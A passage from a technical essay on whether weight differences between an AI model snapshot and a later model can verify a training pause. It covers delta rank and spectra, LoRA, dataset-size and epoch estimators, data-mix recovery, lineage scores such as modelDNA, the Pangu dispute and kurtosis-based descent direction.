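Suppose a gradient has the rows (5, 3, 1), (3, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −3). Each row is the previous one minus (2, 2, 2), so the matrix has rank two, and two tokens could have produced it. Adam keeps only the signs, which gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1). No row of this matrix is a combination of the other two, so its rank is three.

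The same staircase pattern works at any size. In principle, two tokens can give a rank-two gradient whose signs form a matrix of rank 4,096, and a single Adam update would then produce a full-rank delta. Real gradients are unlikely to be this neat, but the example shows that with Adam, a full-rank delta doesn't prove that the model saw even 4,096 tokens.

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

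Exact rank saturates almost at once, so researchers use softer measures of how many directions matter. Altaf (2026) compared five of them in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. He fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, for roughly 700 to 2,100 updates on different kinds of text and compared the deltas with pure noise of the same shape.

Two measures of rank gave very different results for the same delta. Altaf first counted the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest. For Qwen fine-tuned on instructions, this came to 97% of full rank, against 99.6% for noise, so the delta looked almost random. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it drops when a few directions dominate. The delta's stable rank was 9.7% of full rank, against 43.6% for noise. Both results are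 right, because the delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

A checker needs the noise value for the right shape of matrix. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, Altaf gives the stable rank as about

m · n / (√m + √n)²

A 4,096 by 11,008 matrix of independent Gaussian noise with equal variance has a stable rank of about 1,580. A checker who measured a stable rank of 400 and compared it with the maximum of 4,096 would overestimate how concentrated the change is.

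Altaf's runs don't support using the spectrum to estimate the number of training updates. One might expect the strong directions to pull away from the tail as training goes on, because updates repeatedly push them the same way. But about 700 updates on Python code gave a stable rank of 9.4% of the maximum, and about 1,850 updates on instructions gave 9.7%. When he trained on code for as many updates as on instructions, the delta became less concentrated. The content of the data mattered more than the number of updates. Wikipedia text gave 9.3%, and the same text with its words scrambled gave 4.2% after a similar number of updates.

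The spectrum didn't depend on whether the model had learned anything useful. Altaf ran preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, once with the real labels and once with half of them swapped at random. The stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%. Comparing two checkpoints that didn't share a starting point also gave nearly the same value as a real fine-tune, which matters for tests of whether one model descends from another.

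The result also depends on how many blocks are trained. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, used full fine-tuning to make a single edit to a small model and found that fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions were needed to capture 95% of the delta. Training only some of the blocks raised that count by up to 27% in one test and reduced it by up to a factor of ten elsewhere.

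Rounding can distort these measures too. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which trained directly in bfloat16, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the delta he measured was an artefact. He suspects that much of the apparent rank in three deltas between released models, including the RL stage of OLMo 2, is also an artefact. A checker should count how many stored weights are identical in the two models before interpreting the spectrum.

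### LoRA and the rank that the developer picks

LoRA is the one common method where the rank of a delta has an obvious meaning. The developer freezes the snapshot's matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices next to it, B and A. The later model's matrix is

W1 = W0 + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scale. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, their product has rank at most 16. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) states the general rule, that a LoRA delta has at most as many nonzero singular values as the rank the developer chose. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, rank 16 means training about 242,000 numbers instead of 45 million.

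A checker who finds exactly 16 strong directions in every matrix can be fairly confident that the developer used something like LoRA, but can't tell from this how long the training lasted. B and A keep the same shape after 100 updates and after a million, so the rank stays at 16 or below. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters (the B and A matrices) for between 16,000 and 256,000 steps and measured how many bits of information they stored. The amount at 16,000 steps was 14% to 34% lower than after longer training, and later each doubling of the steps added only 2% to 7%. Even if a checker could measure the stored information, an error of 5% could change the estimated number of steps by a factor of two.

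A developer can also merge an adapter into the weights, start a new one and repeat. Each merge raises the rank of the total delta by at most 16. If the checker knows that the developer never used an adapter above rank 16, a delta of rank 160 shows that the developer used at least ten adapters. This lower bound can't exceed 256, because the matrix then has full rank. The rank also doesn't limit how much training each adapter received.

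The developer can also avoid the increase in rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried freezing A at random values and training only B. If a developer reuses the same frozen A every time, the merged deltas are B₁A, B₂A and so on, and their sum, (B₁ + B₂ + …)A, still has rank 16 or less. Or the developer could train all the weights for months, compute the spectrum of the delta and keep only its 16 strongest directions. That would probably reduce performance somewhat, but the delta would look like the product of a short LoRA run.

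### LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

Recent work on the spectra of LoRA and full fine-tuning is mostly about why the two methods behave differently. A checker is more interested in which features of the spectrum depend on the amount of training and which depend on other factors.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared a model's singular vectors (the directions themselves) before and after fine-tuning. For each of the ten strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix, they checked whether any direction in the original matrix resembled it. With LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled nothing in the original, and the researchers called these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 but were absent in a model fine-tuned on math at rank 2,048.

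Intruder dimensions are an imperfect measure of how much training has taken place. Their singular values grew during training. In RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, their number rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and they accumulated when Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned on six tasks in a row. But the number also rose with the learning rate, even between models that reached similar accuracy after the same five passes over the data. At LoRA rank 1, it was about the same whatever the size of the dataset.

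Settings unrelated to the length of training can change the spectrum just as much. For RoBERTa, full fine-tuning gave an effective rank (a count of directions weighted by their strength) of more than 400. LoRA with a nominal rank of 768 gave an effective rank below 50 when Shuttleworth and colleagues held its scaling factor at a common fixed value, and above 100 when they increased the factor in proportion to the rank. The LoRA optimizer also affects the spectrum. *Rank-Efficient LoRA* reports stable ranks of 188, 8 and 5 for updates to GPT-2 from three optimizers.

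A high rank doesn't mean the developer trained all the weights, either. *HyperAdapt* (2025) describes a method that trains only one number per row and one per column of each matrix. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, that is 15,104 numbers, one-sixteenth as many as rank-16 LoRA trains. Yet the deltas for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B had a slowly falling spectrum, which is typical of a high-rank change. This happens because multiplying the rows and columns of a full-rank matrix by different amounts changes it in many directions at once.

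*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found something similar in RL on a model with about 8 billion weights. DoRA and QuanTA, two adapter methods that trained less than 0.6% of the weights, gave deltas with a much higher effective rank than full fine-tuning did. Larger batches, which use more compute per update, made LoRA's spectrum more concentrated, so a checker who took a more concentrated spectrum as a sign of less training would get the direction wrong in this case.

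*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the effective rank of LoRA deltas in eight models and found that it differed between supervised fine-tuning and RL. To find the cause, it moved from supervised fine-tuning to RL in stages, first replacing the example answers with the model's own correct ones, then adjusting how much each answer counted, and finally generating new answers during training. A checker who calibrated on supervised runs therefore could not assume that the same scale applies to an RL run like the one OpenAI paused.

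### Recovering the number of training images

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) uses weight deltas to estimate how many images a model was fine-tuned on, with real success in a narrow setting. The intended use was commercial, since a stock-photo company might want to charge customers by the number of pictures they trained on.

Salama and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text. People often fine-tune it with LoRA on a handful of pictures so that it can draw a particular person, object or style. The researchers fine-tuned 2,350 copies on datasets of known size and released more than 25,000 snapshots of the weights as a benchmark called LoRA-WiSE. Most of the copies started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 300 started from version 2. LoRA adapted 132 layers in each copy.

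For each layer of an unknown model, their method, DSiRe, computes the singular values of A, of B and of their product. It then finds the reference model whose singular values in the same layer are closest, and takes that model's dataset size as the layer's vote. The size with the most votes is the estimate. In the main tests, the reference models came from 15 sets of images and the tested models from 35 other sets, so the method couldn't succeed by recognizing the images.

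| Range of dataset sizes | Possible sizes | Average error, DSiRe | Exact size correct | Average error, lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 images | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 images | 69% | 0.43 images |
| 1 to 50 images | 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.48 images | 86% | 1.56 images |
| 1 to 1,000 images | 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 41.77 images | 92% | 68.62 images |

The last column shows results for a version that used only the norm of each matrix. It did almost as well in the two smaller ranges, so the norm carries much of the signal. The rest of the spectrum helped mainly with large datasets. The method also chose from five or six possible sizes, which is easier than estimating an arbitrary number, and it was never tested on other sizes, such as 37 images.

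The deltas got shorter as the datasets got larger. Salama and colleagues suggest that this is because a model overfits faster to a small dataset, which moves its weights further. Nagarajan and Kolter found the opposite in small networks trained from scratch, where the distance grew with the amount of data. Whether the distance grows or shrinks with more data therefore depends on how the model is trained.

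The explanation also shows why DSiRe doesn't measure the amount of training. In the two smaller ranges, every model in the main tests had 1,200 updates with one image per update, so a model with one image saw it 1,200 times and a model with 50 images saw each about 24 times. In the largest range, every model had 1,000 updates of eight images. Within each range, the models used about the same compute but saw different numbers of distinct images. To verify a pause, the checker would need to know the number of updates, which Salama and colleagues held constant.

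They tested how well the method coped with other settings, changing one at a time:

- LoRA rank made little difference. With ranks of 16, 32 and 64, the average error in the middle range was 1.67, 1.48 and 1.41 images. Salama and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each rank.
- Random seeds, which set the starting values of the adapter among other things, lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points when they varied from model to model.
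- A different batch size raised the error to 1.94 images and lowered accuracy to 81.5%.
- The number of updates mattered somewhat more. The error was 2.43 images for models with 300 updates and 1.40 for models with 1,400.
- On Stable Diffusion 2, the error was 2.51 images and the accuracy 77%.

The tests at different numbers of updates are encouraging for a photo company, which wants the same answer whether a customer trained for 300 updates or 1,400. But if the number of images can be read correctly at either length, a checker can't use that reading to distinguish a short run from one more than four times as long.

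The method was also easy to disrupt. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the training pictures, accuracy in the middle range fell from 86% to 60% and the error rose to 4.62 images. Mirroring is a routine way to enlarge a small dataset, so a developer could disrupt the method without meaning to hide anything.

Later work has recovered more information from LoRA weights, but again not the length of training. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) predicted the size of the training dataset from adapters, and a small network that read singular values was right 73.1% of the time. A more complex network, designed to ignore differences between adapters that don't affect the model, was right 46.8% of the time. The paper concludes that this network was probably detecting which of ten image classes the dataset contained and counting them, which would give 46.1%. *W2T* (2026) used LoRA weights to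 predict attributes of the training data, such as facial features or bird traits, and how well an adapter would perform.

### Predicting the training epoch from weights

Another approach is to train a predictor on many models whose histories are known. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, did this with "model zoos", populations of small networks trained under controlled conditions. The networks had between 100 and 4,970 weights and classified simple images, such as handwritten digits. They saved each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) or at fewer checkpoints.

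They first trained a separate network to compress a model's weights into a shorter list of numbers, without telling it anything about the model's history. They then fitted a linear formula from that list to properties such as the epoch, the learning rate and the accuracy. They scored most predictions by R², where 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

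Of the quantities estimated in this literature, the epoch is the closest to what a checker wants to know. When the networks differed only in their random seed, the score for predicting the epoch was 97%. Simple statistics of the weights, such as the mean and variance in each layer, scored 96.4% on the same networks. With a fixed recipe, the weights evolve so regularly that almost any summary of them can be used to estimate the epoch.

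Then Schürholt and colleagues used the same tiny architecture and the same images but varied the learning rate, the activation function and the method for choosing the starting weights. The score for predicting the epoch fell to 16.7%. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, so after the same number of epochs some networks had moved far and others had barely moved. On larger zoos, with about 30,000 networks each and seven settings varying, the score for the epoch was between 50% and 53%. Scores were 37% to 49% for the learning rate and 16% to 35% for the fraction of the data used for training. A network's accuracy was much easier to predict, with scores of 91% to 96%.

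The scores dropped again when the predictor was tested on networks trained on other images. A version trained on the handwritten-digit zoo scored 34.7% at predicting the epoch of new networks from the same zoo. It scored 6.9% on networks trained on pictures of clothing, 9% on house numbers, and −13% on everyday objects and animals. All these networks had the same architecture and range of settings, and only the training images differed. The simple weight statistics did better on the three other sets, scoring 27.8%, 13.4% and 19.2%, but all these scores are too low to help enforce an agreement.

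### Recovering the mix of training data

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, start from the same two files as a checker, a base model and a fine-tuned descendant, but estimate what the model trained on. Their method works in three steps:

1. Blend the two models in 15 different proportions, which gives a row of imitation checkpoints on the straight line between them.
2. At each imitation checkpoint, take sample texts from each candidate domain and compute the gradient for each text. Then measure how strongly a training step on that text would push the model towards the fine-tuned one.
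3. Average these scores by domain and convert them into proportions, either using a fixed formula or using a small network trained on fine-tunes with known mixes.

They tested this on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, with four text datasets. For each combination they made 40 fine-tunes, each on 5,000 examples with a different mix of categories. They trained the small network on 32 of the fine-tunes and tested it on the other 8, so the test models were made the same way as the training models. The network's average error in a category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares every time.

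A checker could use something like this to test the label on a safety patch. If the developer says the patch contained only examples of refusing dangerous requests, the delta should point in the direction that such examples push the model. But the checker has to supply texts from every relevant domain, because the method always produces shares that add up to 100%. If the developer also trained on cyberattack tasks and the checker has no such texts, the method assigns that domain's share to the others.

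*WARP* doesn't estimate how much training took place, and its results suggest that the method would be bad at it. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 models after 9, 12 and 18 epochs on news articles. The error was 13.0, 14.7 and 12.4 percentage points, so doubling the training made little difference. They present this as a strength, which it is for their purpose. The imitation checkpoints, which lie on a straight line between the two models, usually worked better than real ones from the middle of training, perhaps because the real path is noisy. For a given pair of models, that line is the same however much training separates them.

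Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method scales to large language models. Companies usually adapt these models in several stages with different objectives, and a straight line may approximate the resulting training path poorly.

### Why the later model has to resemble the examples

All these estimators learn a relationship that held in a particular collection of models. In Salama and colleagues' main tests, a shorter delta meant more images because the learning rate and the number of updates didn't vary. Halving the learning rate also shortens the delta, so a predictor trained on the old collection would probably overestimate the number of images.

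A larger collection can't fully solve this. Suppose one developer makes 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and another makes 10,000 at 10⁻⁶, using plain gradient descent on similar data. If the gradients change slowly, both will end at nearly the same weights, so the length, rank and spectrum of the delta will be nearly identical. Any predictor that sees only the two models then has to give nearly the same answer for both runs, and it will be wrong by a large factor for at least one. Adding both kinds of run to the collection would teach the predictor to give a wide range, which would reflect the uncertainty but wouldn't give a checker a usable upper bound.

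The published errors are averages over models similar to the examples. A mean error of 1.48 images doesn't rule out a much larger error for a particular model, and it doesn't apply to a model with a different history. The covert adversary that Shavit describes would choose a training recipe outside the collection, or one inside it that produces a misleadingly small estimate. Mirror images caused problems for DSiRe even though nobody had designed them to.

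The estimators could still help if the developer discloses its recipe and has reliable records to support it. The checker could then extend Shiromani's repeat-run test by training reference models from the snapshot for different numbers of updates and seeing which one the later model resembles most. Schürholt and colleagues' 97% result is more relevant when the recipe is fixed, though it comes from networks with 100 weights.

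The compute required would depend on how many reference models the checker needs. Salama and colleagues used 90 in the smaller ranges, each taking 30 to 50 minutes on a single graphics chip. They still got about 80% accuracy with a single set of images, which requires six reference models. For a safety patch with 1,000 updates on a frontier model, six reference runs of similar length would take about six times the compute of the patch, and 90 would take about 90 times.

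## Testing whether the later model descends from the snapshot

A delta measures training only if the developer made the later model by training the snapshot further. A checker therefore has to test whether this is true before estimating how far the weights have moved.

Any two models' weights can be subtracted if their matrices have the same shapes, even if the models are unrelated. The weights of two unrelated models lie at nearly right angles to each other, so if both sets have the same length, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, by Pythagoras' theorem. A checker who divided this distance by the longest possible step would get a number of updates even though no training connects the two models. The checker might not detect the mistake from the spectrum, as Altaf's comparison of checkpoints with different starting points showed.

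If the later model is unrelated to the snapshot, the developer may not have broken its promise, since it could have trained the later model before the pause began. The checker can't use the snapshot to confirm this and would need a hash of the later model from before the pause.

The later model can also be related to the snapshot without descending from it. The developer may have gone back to an older checkpoint because the snapshot had a fault, or both models may come from a common ancestor. Suppose the snapshot is the checkpoint at update 100,000. Before the pause, the developer also started a branch at update 80,000 and trained it for 5,000 updates, and it now presents that branch as the later model. The two models are separated by 25,000 updates, 20,000 on the main run and 5,000 on the branch, all made before the pause. Dividing the distance between the models by the longest step gives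 a valid lower bound on those 25,000 updates, but not on the training since the commitment, which was zero.

### The centered residual score

The simplest test is the cosine between the two models' weights, treated as two long vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights by a small fraction of the vector's length, so a fine-tuned model and its parent have a cosine close to 1.

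Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that is harder to manipulate because it doesn't change if a developer reorders or rescales the neurons inside a block. A block is the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. Each one takes a list of d numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), computes a correction and adds it to the list, which is why researchers call it a residual block. In the feed-forward part of the block, an input matrix expands the d numbers to a longer list, a nonlinear function changes that list, and an output matrix shrinks it back to d numbers.

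The score takes four steps:

1. For each block, multiply the output matrix by the input matrix, ignoring the nonlinear function. This gives a square matrix M with d rows and d columns.
2. Remove the part of M that lies along the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is E = M − (tr(M)/d) · I, where tr(M), the trace, is the sum of M's diagonal entries.
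3. Write E as one long list and scale it to length one.
4. Compute the cosine between every block of one model and every block of the other, find the pairing of blocks with the highest total, and average the cosines over that pairing. Blocks with an unusually weak identity part count for less.

The second step is necessary because training gives unrelated models a similar identity part. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the input and output matrices of trained models from six language-model families, then tried to re-pair them by how strongly each pair's product aligned with the identity matrix. They matched every pair correctly, compared with at most 4% in untrained models. Since this pattern appears in any trained model of this kind, it can't show that one model descends from another. Used alone as a lineage test, it had an AUROC of 0.417, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related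 pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

A small example shows the effect of removing the identity part. Suppose one model's M has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), and another's has the rows (−2, −2) and (1, −2). Their cosine is 0.57, which might suggest that the models are related. Both matrices have a trace of −4, so removing the identity part means adding 2 to each diagonal entry. This leaves the rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1) for the first model and (0, −2) and (1, 0) for the second, and the cosine between these remainders is exactly 0.

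The gain is smaller in real models. Thakur and Khoury found an average similarity of 0.027 between independently trained GPT-2 models before the removal and 0.0015 after it. The similarity measure separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly both with and without the removal.

### Results on models with known ancestry

For their main language-model test, Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2 models, each with six blocks and about 30 million weights, on simple children's stories. From each one they made seven descendants by continuing the training for one more pass through the data, merging a LoRA adapter, deleting small weights (pruning) or rounding the weights. For each original, they also trained a student model from fresh weights to imitate it, since imitation copies behaviour without passing on any weights. They scored 45 pairs built from three of the eight originals.

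| Model compared with the original | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 8 merged in | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| One more pass through the data | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights deleted | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Student trained to imitate it | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so the separation was perfect. The plain cosine between the weights also separated these pairs perfectly, and it would probably be enough if the developer has disguised nothing. Comparing only the two models' singular values was much worse, with an AUROC of 0.73.

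The more realistic test used public models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Three descend from that model. Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat version, scored 0.995 against the base model, and the open chatbot Vicuna scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta trained further on programming text, scored 0.336. Seven other models have the same number and size of matrices, but their developers trained them from scratch. According to the paper's text, all seven scored below 0.00005 in absolute value, but its table lists 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA-7B. Even the higher figure is less than 1/800 of Code Llama's score, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

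The tiny scores are expected because the remainder E has so many entries, about 16.8 million per block for Llama 2 7B. Two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, and averaging over 32 blocks reduces it further. A score of 0.336 can't plausibly arise by chance.

The formal statistical evidence is much weaker than this gap suggests. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds the reference model's highest score with any independently trained model. With n independent models, the p-value, roughly the chance of a false alarm, can't go below 1/(n + 1), or 12.5% for seven models. The comparison models must also match the snapshot's number of blocks and its width d. A frontier developer's architecture is usually secret, so outsiders are unlikely to have trained a matching model. A checker could instead use the pairing in step 4. If the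 best pairing puts all 32 blocks in their original order, that alone is strong evidence, because a random pairing would almost never do so.

A developer can also try to lower the score deliberately. On small networks, Thakur and Khoury searched for changes to the weights that reduce the score without hurting the network much. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the loss by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level raised the loss by 12%. This matters most in copyright disputes, where a company accused of copying wants its model to look unrelated. Under a pause promise, a developer will usually want the later model to look like a very close descendant. It would want a low score only if it claimed that the later model came from a separate project finished before the pause.

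### Using the score to estimate training length

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored almost 1 and Code Llama scored 0.336, so the score may measure how long each was trained. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) report that they started from Llama 2's weights and trained the 7-billion-weight version on 500 billion more tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 125,000 updates. They kept Llama 2's original learning rate because it gave better results than the lower rates normally used for fine-tuning. They then made another 3,000 updates on longer texts.

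Ordinary fine-tunes involve far less training. Thakur and Khoury don't say how much training Llama 2 Chat or Vicuna received, but Rozière and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Code Llama on about 5 billion further tokens in smaller batches, or roughly 9,500 updates. That is 1% of the tokens in the main stage and about 8% of the updates. So the score does fall when a developer trains a model for much longer at a high learning rate.

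These three public models don't give a calibration curve, though. Two of them have practically the same score, and the third differs from them in learning rate and data as well as training length. If a checker assumes that the score falls by the same percentage with every update and fits this to Code Llama, the score halves about every 79,000 updates, and Llama 2 Chat's 0.995 corresponds to fewer than 600 updates. For the small GPT-2 models, one more pass through 50,000 stories in batches of eight is about 6,250 updates, and a score of 0.980 after that many implies a halving about every 214,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.7, and the checker can't tell from either model's weights which one applies to a third model.

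The score can also fall for reasons other than longer training. When Thakur and Khoury copied some of a small network's 16 blocks into an unrelated network, the score rose almost in step with the number copied. A score of 0.5 could therefore result from long training or from half the blocks coming from elsewhere.

A high score doesn't put an upper bound on the amount of training either. If the developer freezes 30 of 32 blocks and trains the other two for a year, the frozen blocks alone keep the average near 0.94. RL would probably not show up, because changes as small as those Shiromani measured would leave the score only a few millionths below 1.

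### modelDNA and its verdicts

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned several published lineage tests into a free tool. It compares a model with a database of 37 possible ancestors, using four kinds of evidence:

- the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each matrix, layer by layer;
- the small vectors that scale or shift a layer's numbers, such as biases;
- the cosine between samples of about half a million weights for each type of matrix, taken from the same positions in both models;
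- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in some of the layers.

The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, or about 1% to 2%. Developers could be more willing to agree to a check as a result, because a thief can't do much with 2% of a model's weights. However, the sampled positions come from a fixed formula that anyone can look up, so a dishonest developer could prepare exactly those weights. To prevent this, the checker would have to choose new random positions after the developer had committed to both files.

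A formula combines the four results into a probability that the models are related, and the tool then assigns one of eight verdicts. Four of them form a rough scale of how much the weights have changed: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, and same lineage, which covers heavier continued training. The other four are likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, and insufficient evidence. The tool requires a probability of at least 0.90 for a positive verdict and leaves anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir set these limits cautiously because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship.

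They tested the tool on 15 public models whose developers had documented their parentage. For each of the 13 that counted towards the main score, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for any of 107 wrong pairings was 0.660. They scored the other two, both hard cases, separately. In one, the developer had expanded a model from 32 layers to 48, and the tool returned no match because it can't compare models of different depths. The other was in a compressed 4-bit format that the tool can't unpack, so it gave no verdict, although it still ranked the true parent first.

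The probabilities don't measure how much training took place. The thirteen included Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers made them by training existing models further on code. Both had probabilities of at least 0.980, while a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma model had the 0.943. The formula's coefficients come from artificially generated models, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the exact probabilities are less reliable than the rankings.

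One of the tool's mistakes matters more for a pause on training than its accuracy does. It classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, as a merely quantized copy because the model had a cosine of 0.9998 with its parent. A 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, which had received no further training, had a lower cosine with its parent, 0.998. Because light fine-tuning and heavy rounding can produce such close values, a checker can't tell them apart with a similarity threshold and has to repeat the declared rounding exactly.

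The benchmark also left out the comparison that matters most for checking a pause. Bin Adil and Aamir didn't count a wrong parent from the same family as an error, because those models really are related. When two such candidates score within 0.03 of each other, the tool declares a tie. But a developer that secretly trained the snapshot for another month and then fine-tuned the result would create this problem, because the snapshot and the secretly trained model would be closely related candidate parents, and the checker would never have seen the second one.

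The tool can also work out the recipe of a merged model (an average of several models' weights), a case that the step-length inequality doesn't cover. It finds the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the sampled weights, with the shares adding up to one. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The candidates have to include the true parents, and a developer that merged in a secret model wouldn't list it. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool only the grandparents of a model called AlphaMonarch, it assigned one of them a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than the merge recipe.

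### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its Chinese competitor Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) presented the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices used for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves so that only the shapes mattered, then correlated each curve with its counterpart in the other model. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927.

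Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said it had developed and trained the model independently rather than continuing to train another manufacturer's model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the group's analysis was no longer on GitHub, where it was first posted, though an archived copy remained.

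Even unrelated models often have similar curves. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The Pangu result of 0.927 is unusual and deserves an explanation, but it is barely above the top of the Qwen range, so it is much weaker evidence than a score of 0.336 when unrelated models score about 0.0001.

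Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued for days about the 0.927 score until someone showed it next to the figures for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Their tool therefore prints the range for unrelated models next to every score. In a pause, the most useful comparison would be with other models that the same developer trained from scratch using a similar recipe, since these are the unrelated models most likely to look alike. Only the developer has them, so the agreement would have to require it to provide some.

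The dispute also makes it hard to learn from Pangu how long a fingerprint lasts. Yoon and colleagues point out that Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and conclude that their fingerprint survives even that much continued training. This conclusion holds only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is disputed. Their undisputed examples include Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B, two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, and a model that Alibaba converted from an earlier Qwen. The curves stayed similar through that conversion, but none of these cases is known to involve close to 13 trillion tokens.

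### Parents, children and the direction of training

Cosine similarity and distance are symmetric, so neither can show which of two models came first. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to recover whole family trees of models, including the direction of each link, from weights alone. They built a collection of more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers that they fine-tuned from public models over several generations.

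They identified each model's parent by comparing the distances between models' weights. In a tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree. A child was closer to its parent than to its siblings, even when the siblings' training differed only in the random seed. This could help with the branching problem described above. If the developer had also committed to an earlier checkpoint, the checker could see whether the later model was closer to the snapshot or to that older ancestor.

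To find the direction, they used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For weights w with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Because kurtosis uses a fourth power, a few very large weights push it much higher than 3, its value for normally distributed weights. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rose almost steadily during general pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning on a specific task. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently. So in a family of fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis is probably the ancestor.

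The algorithm combines the two measures by scoring each possible link by distance, adding a penalty if the link's direction conflicts with the kurtosis, and finding the tree that connects all the models with the lowest total score. On trees of LoRA fine-tunes with varying ranks, it got every link right. With full fine-tuning, it got three of five trees completely right and reached 85% accuracy on the other two, where the kurtosis gave the wrong direction for some links. On a larger tree with five generations, accuracy was 79%.

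The rule for telling which of two models came first reverses between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the checker must know which took place. Horwitz and colleagues assume that this is known. In one test they used five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each more general than the one before. They got the directions right only after they treated the later training as pretraining and reversed the rule. In a pause, the developer might say it had only fine-tuned the snapshot on a few safety examples when it had really continued pretraining. A checker who believed this would apply the wrong rule and could conclude that the later model was the older one.

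Kurtosis is an unreliable way to estimate the amount of training, even though it changes fairly steadily. If a developer continued pretraining and then fine-tuned the model, the kurtosis would rise and then fall, and it could end up where it started.

### Inferring the fine-tuning path

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026), the newest work on the direction of descent, uses the probability that each model assigns to example texts rather than the models' weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and models fine-tuned further from that one tend to inherit the increase.

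The test compares each pair of models on a list of tasks and calculates how much higher the average log-probability on each task is for the possible child than for the possible parent. If the guess is right, only one task should show a large increase, because the child received one extra round of fine-tuning. If the possible parent is actually the grandparent, two tasks should show an increase. If the roles are reversed, the log-probability should drop instead. The score for each pair is therefore the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the largest drop, whichever is bigger.

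In an invented example, if the changes on math, summarization and translation are 0, 0 and 0.8, the score is 0.8, which suggests that the two models are parent and child. Changes of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 give a score of 0.3, and changes of 0, −0.6 and 0 give −0.6. The method then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

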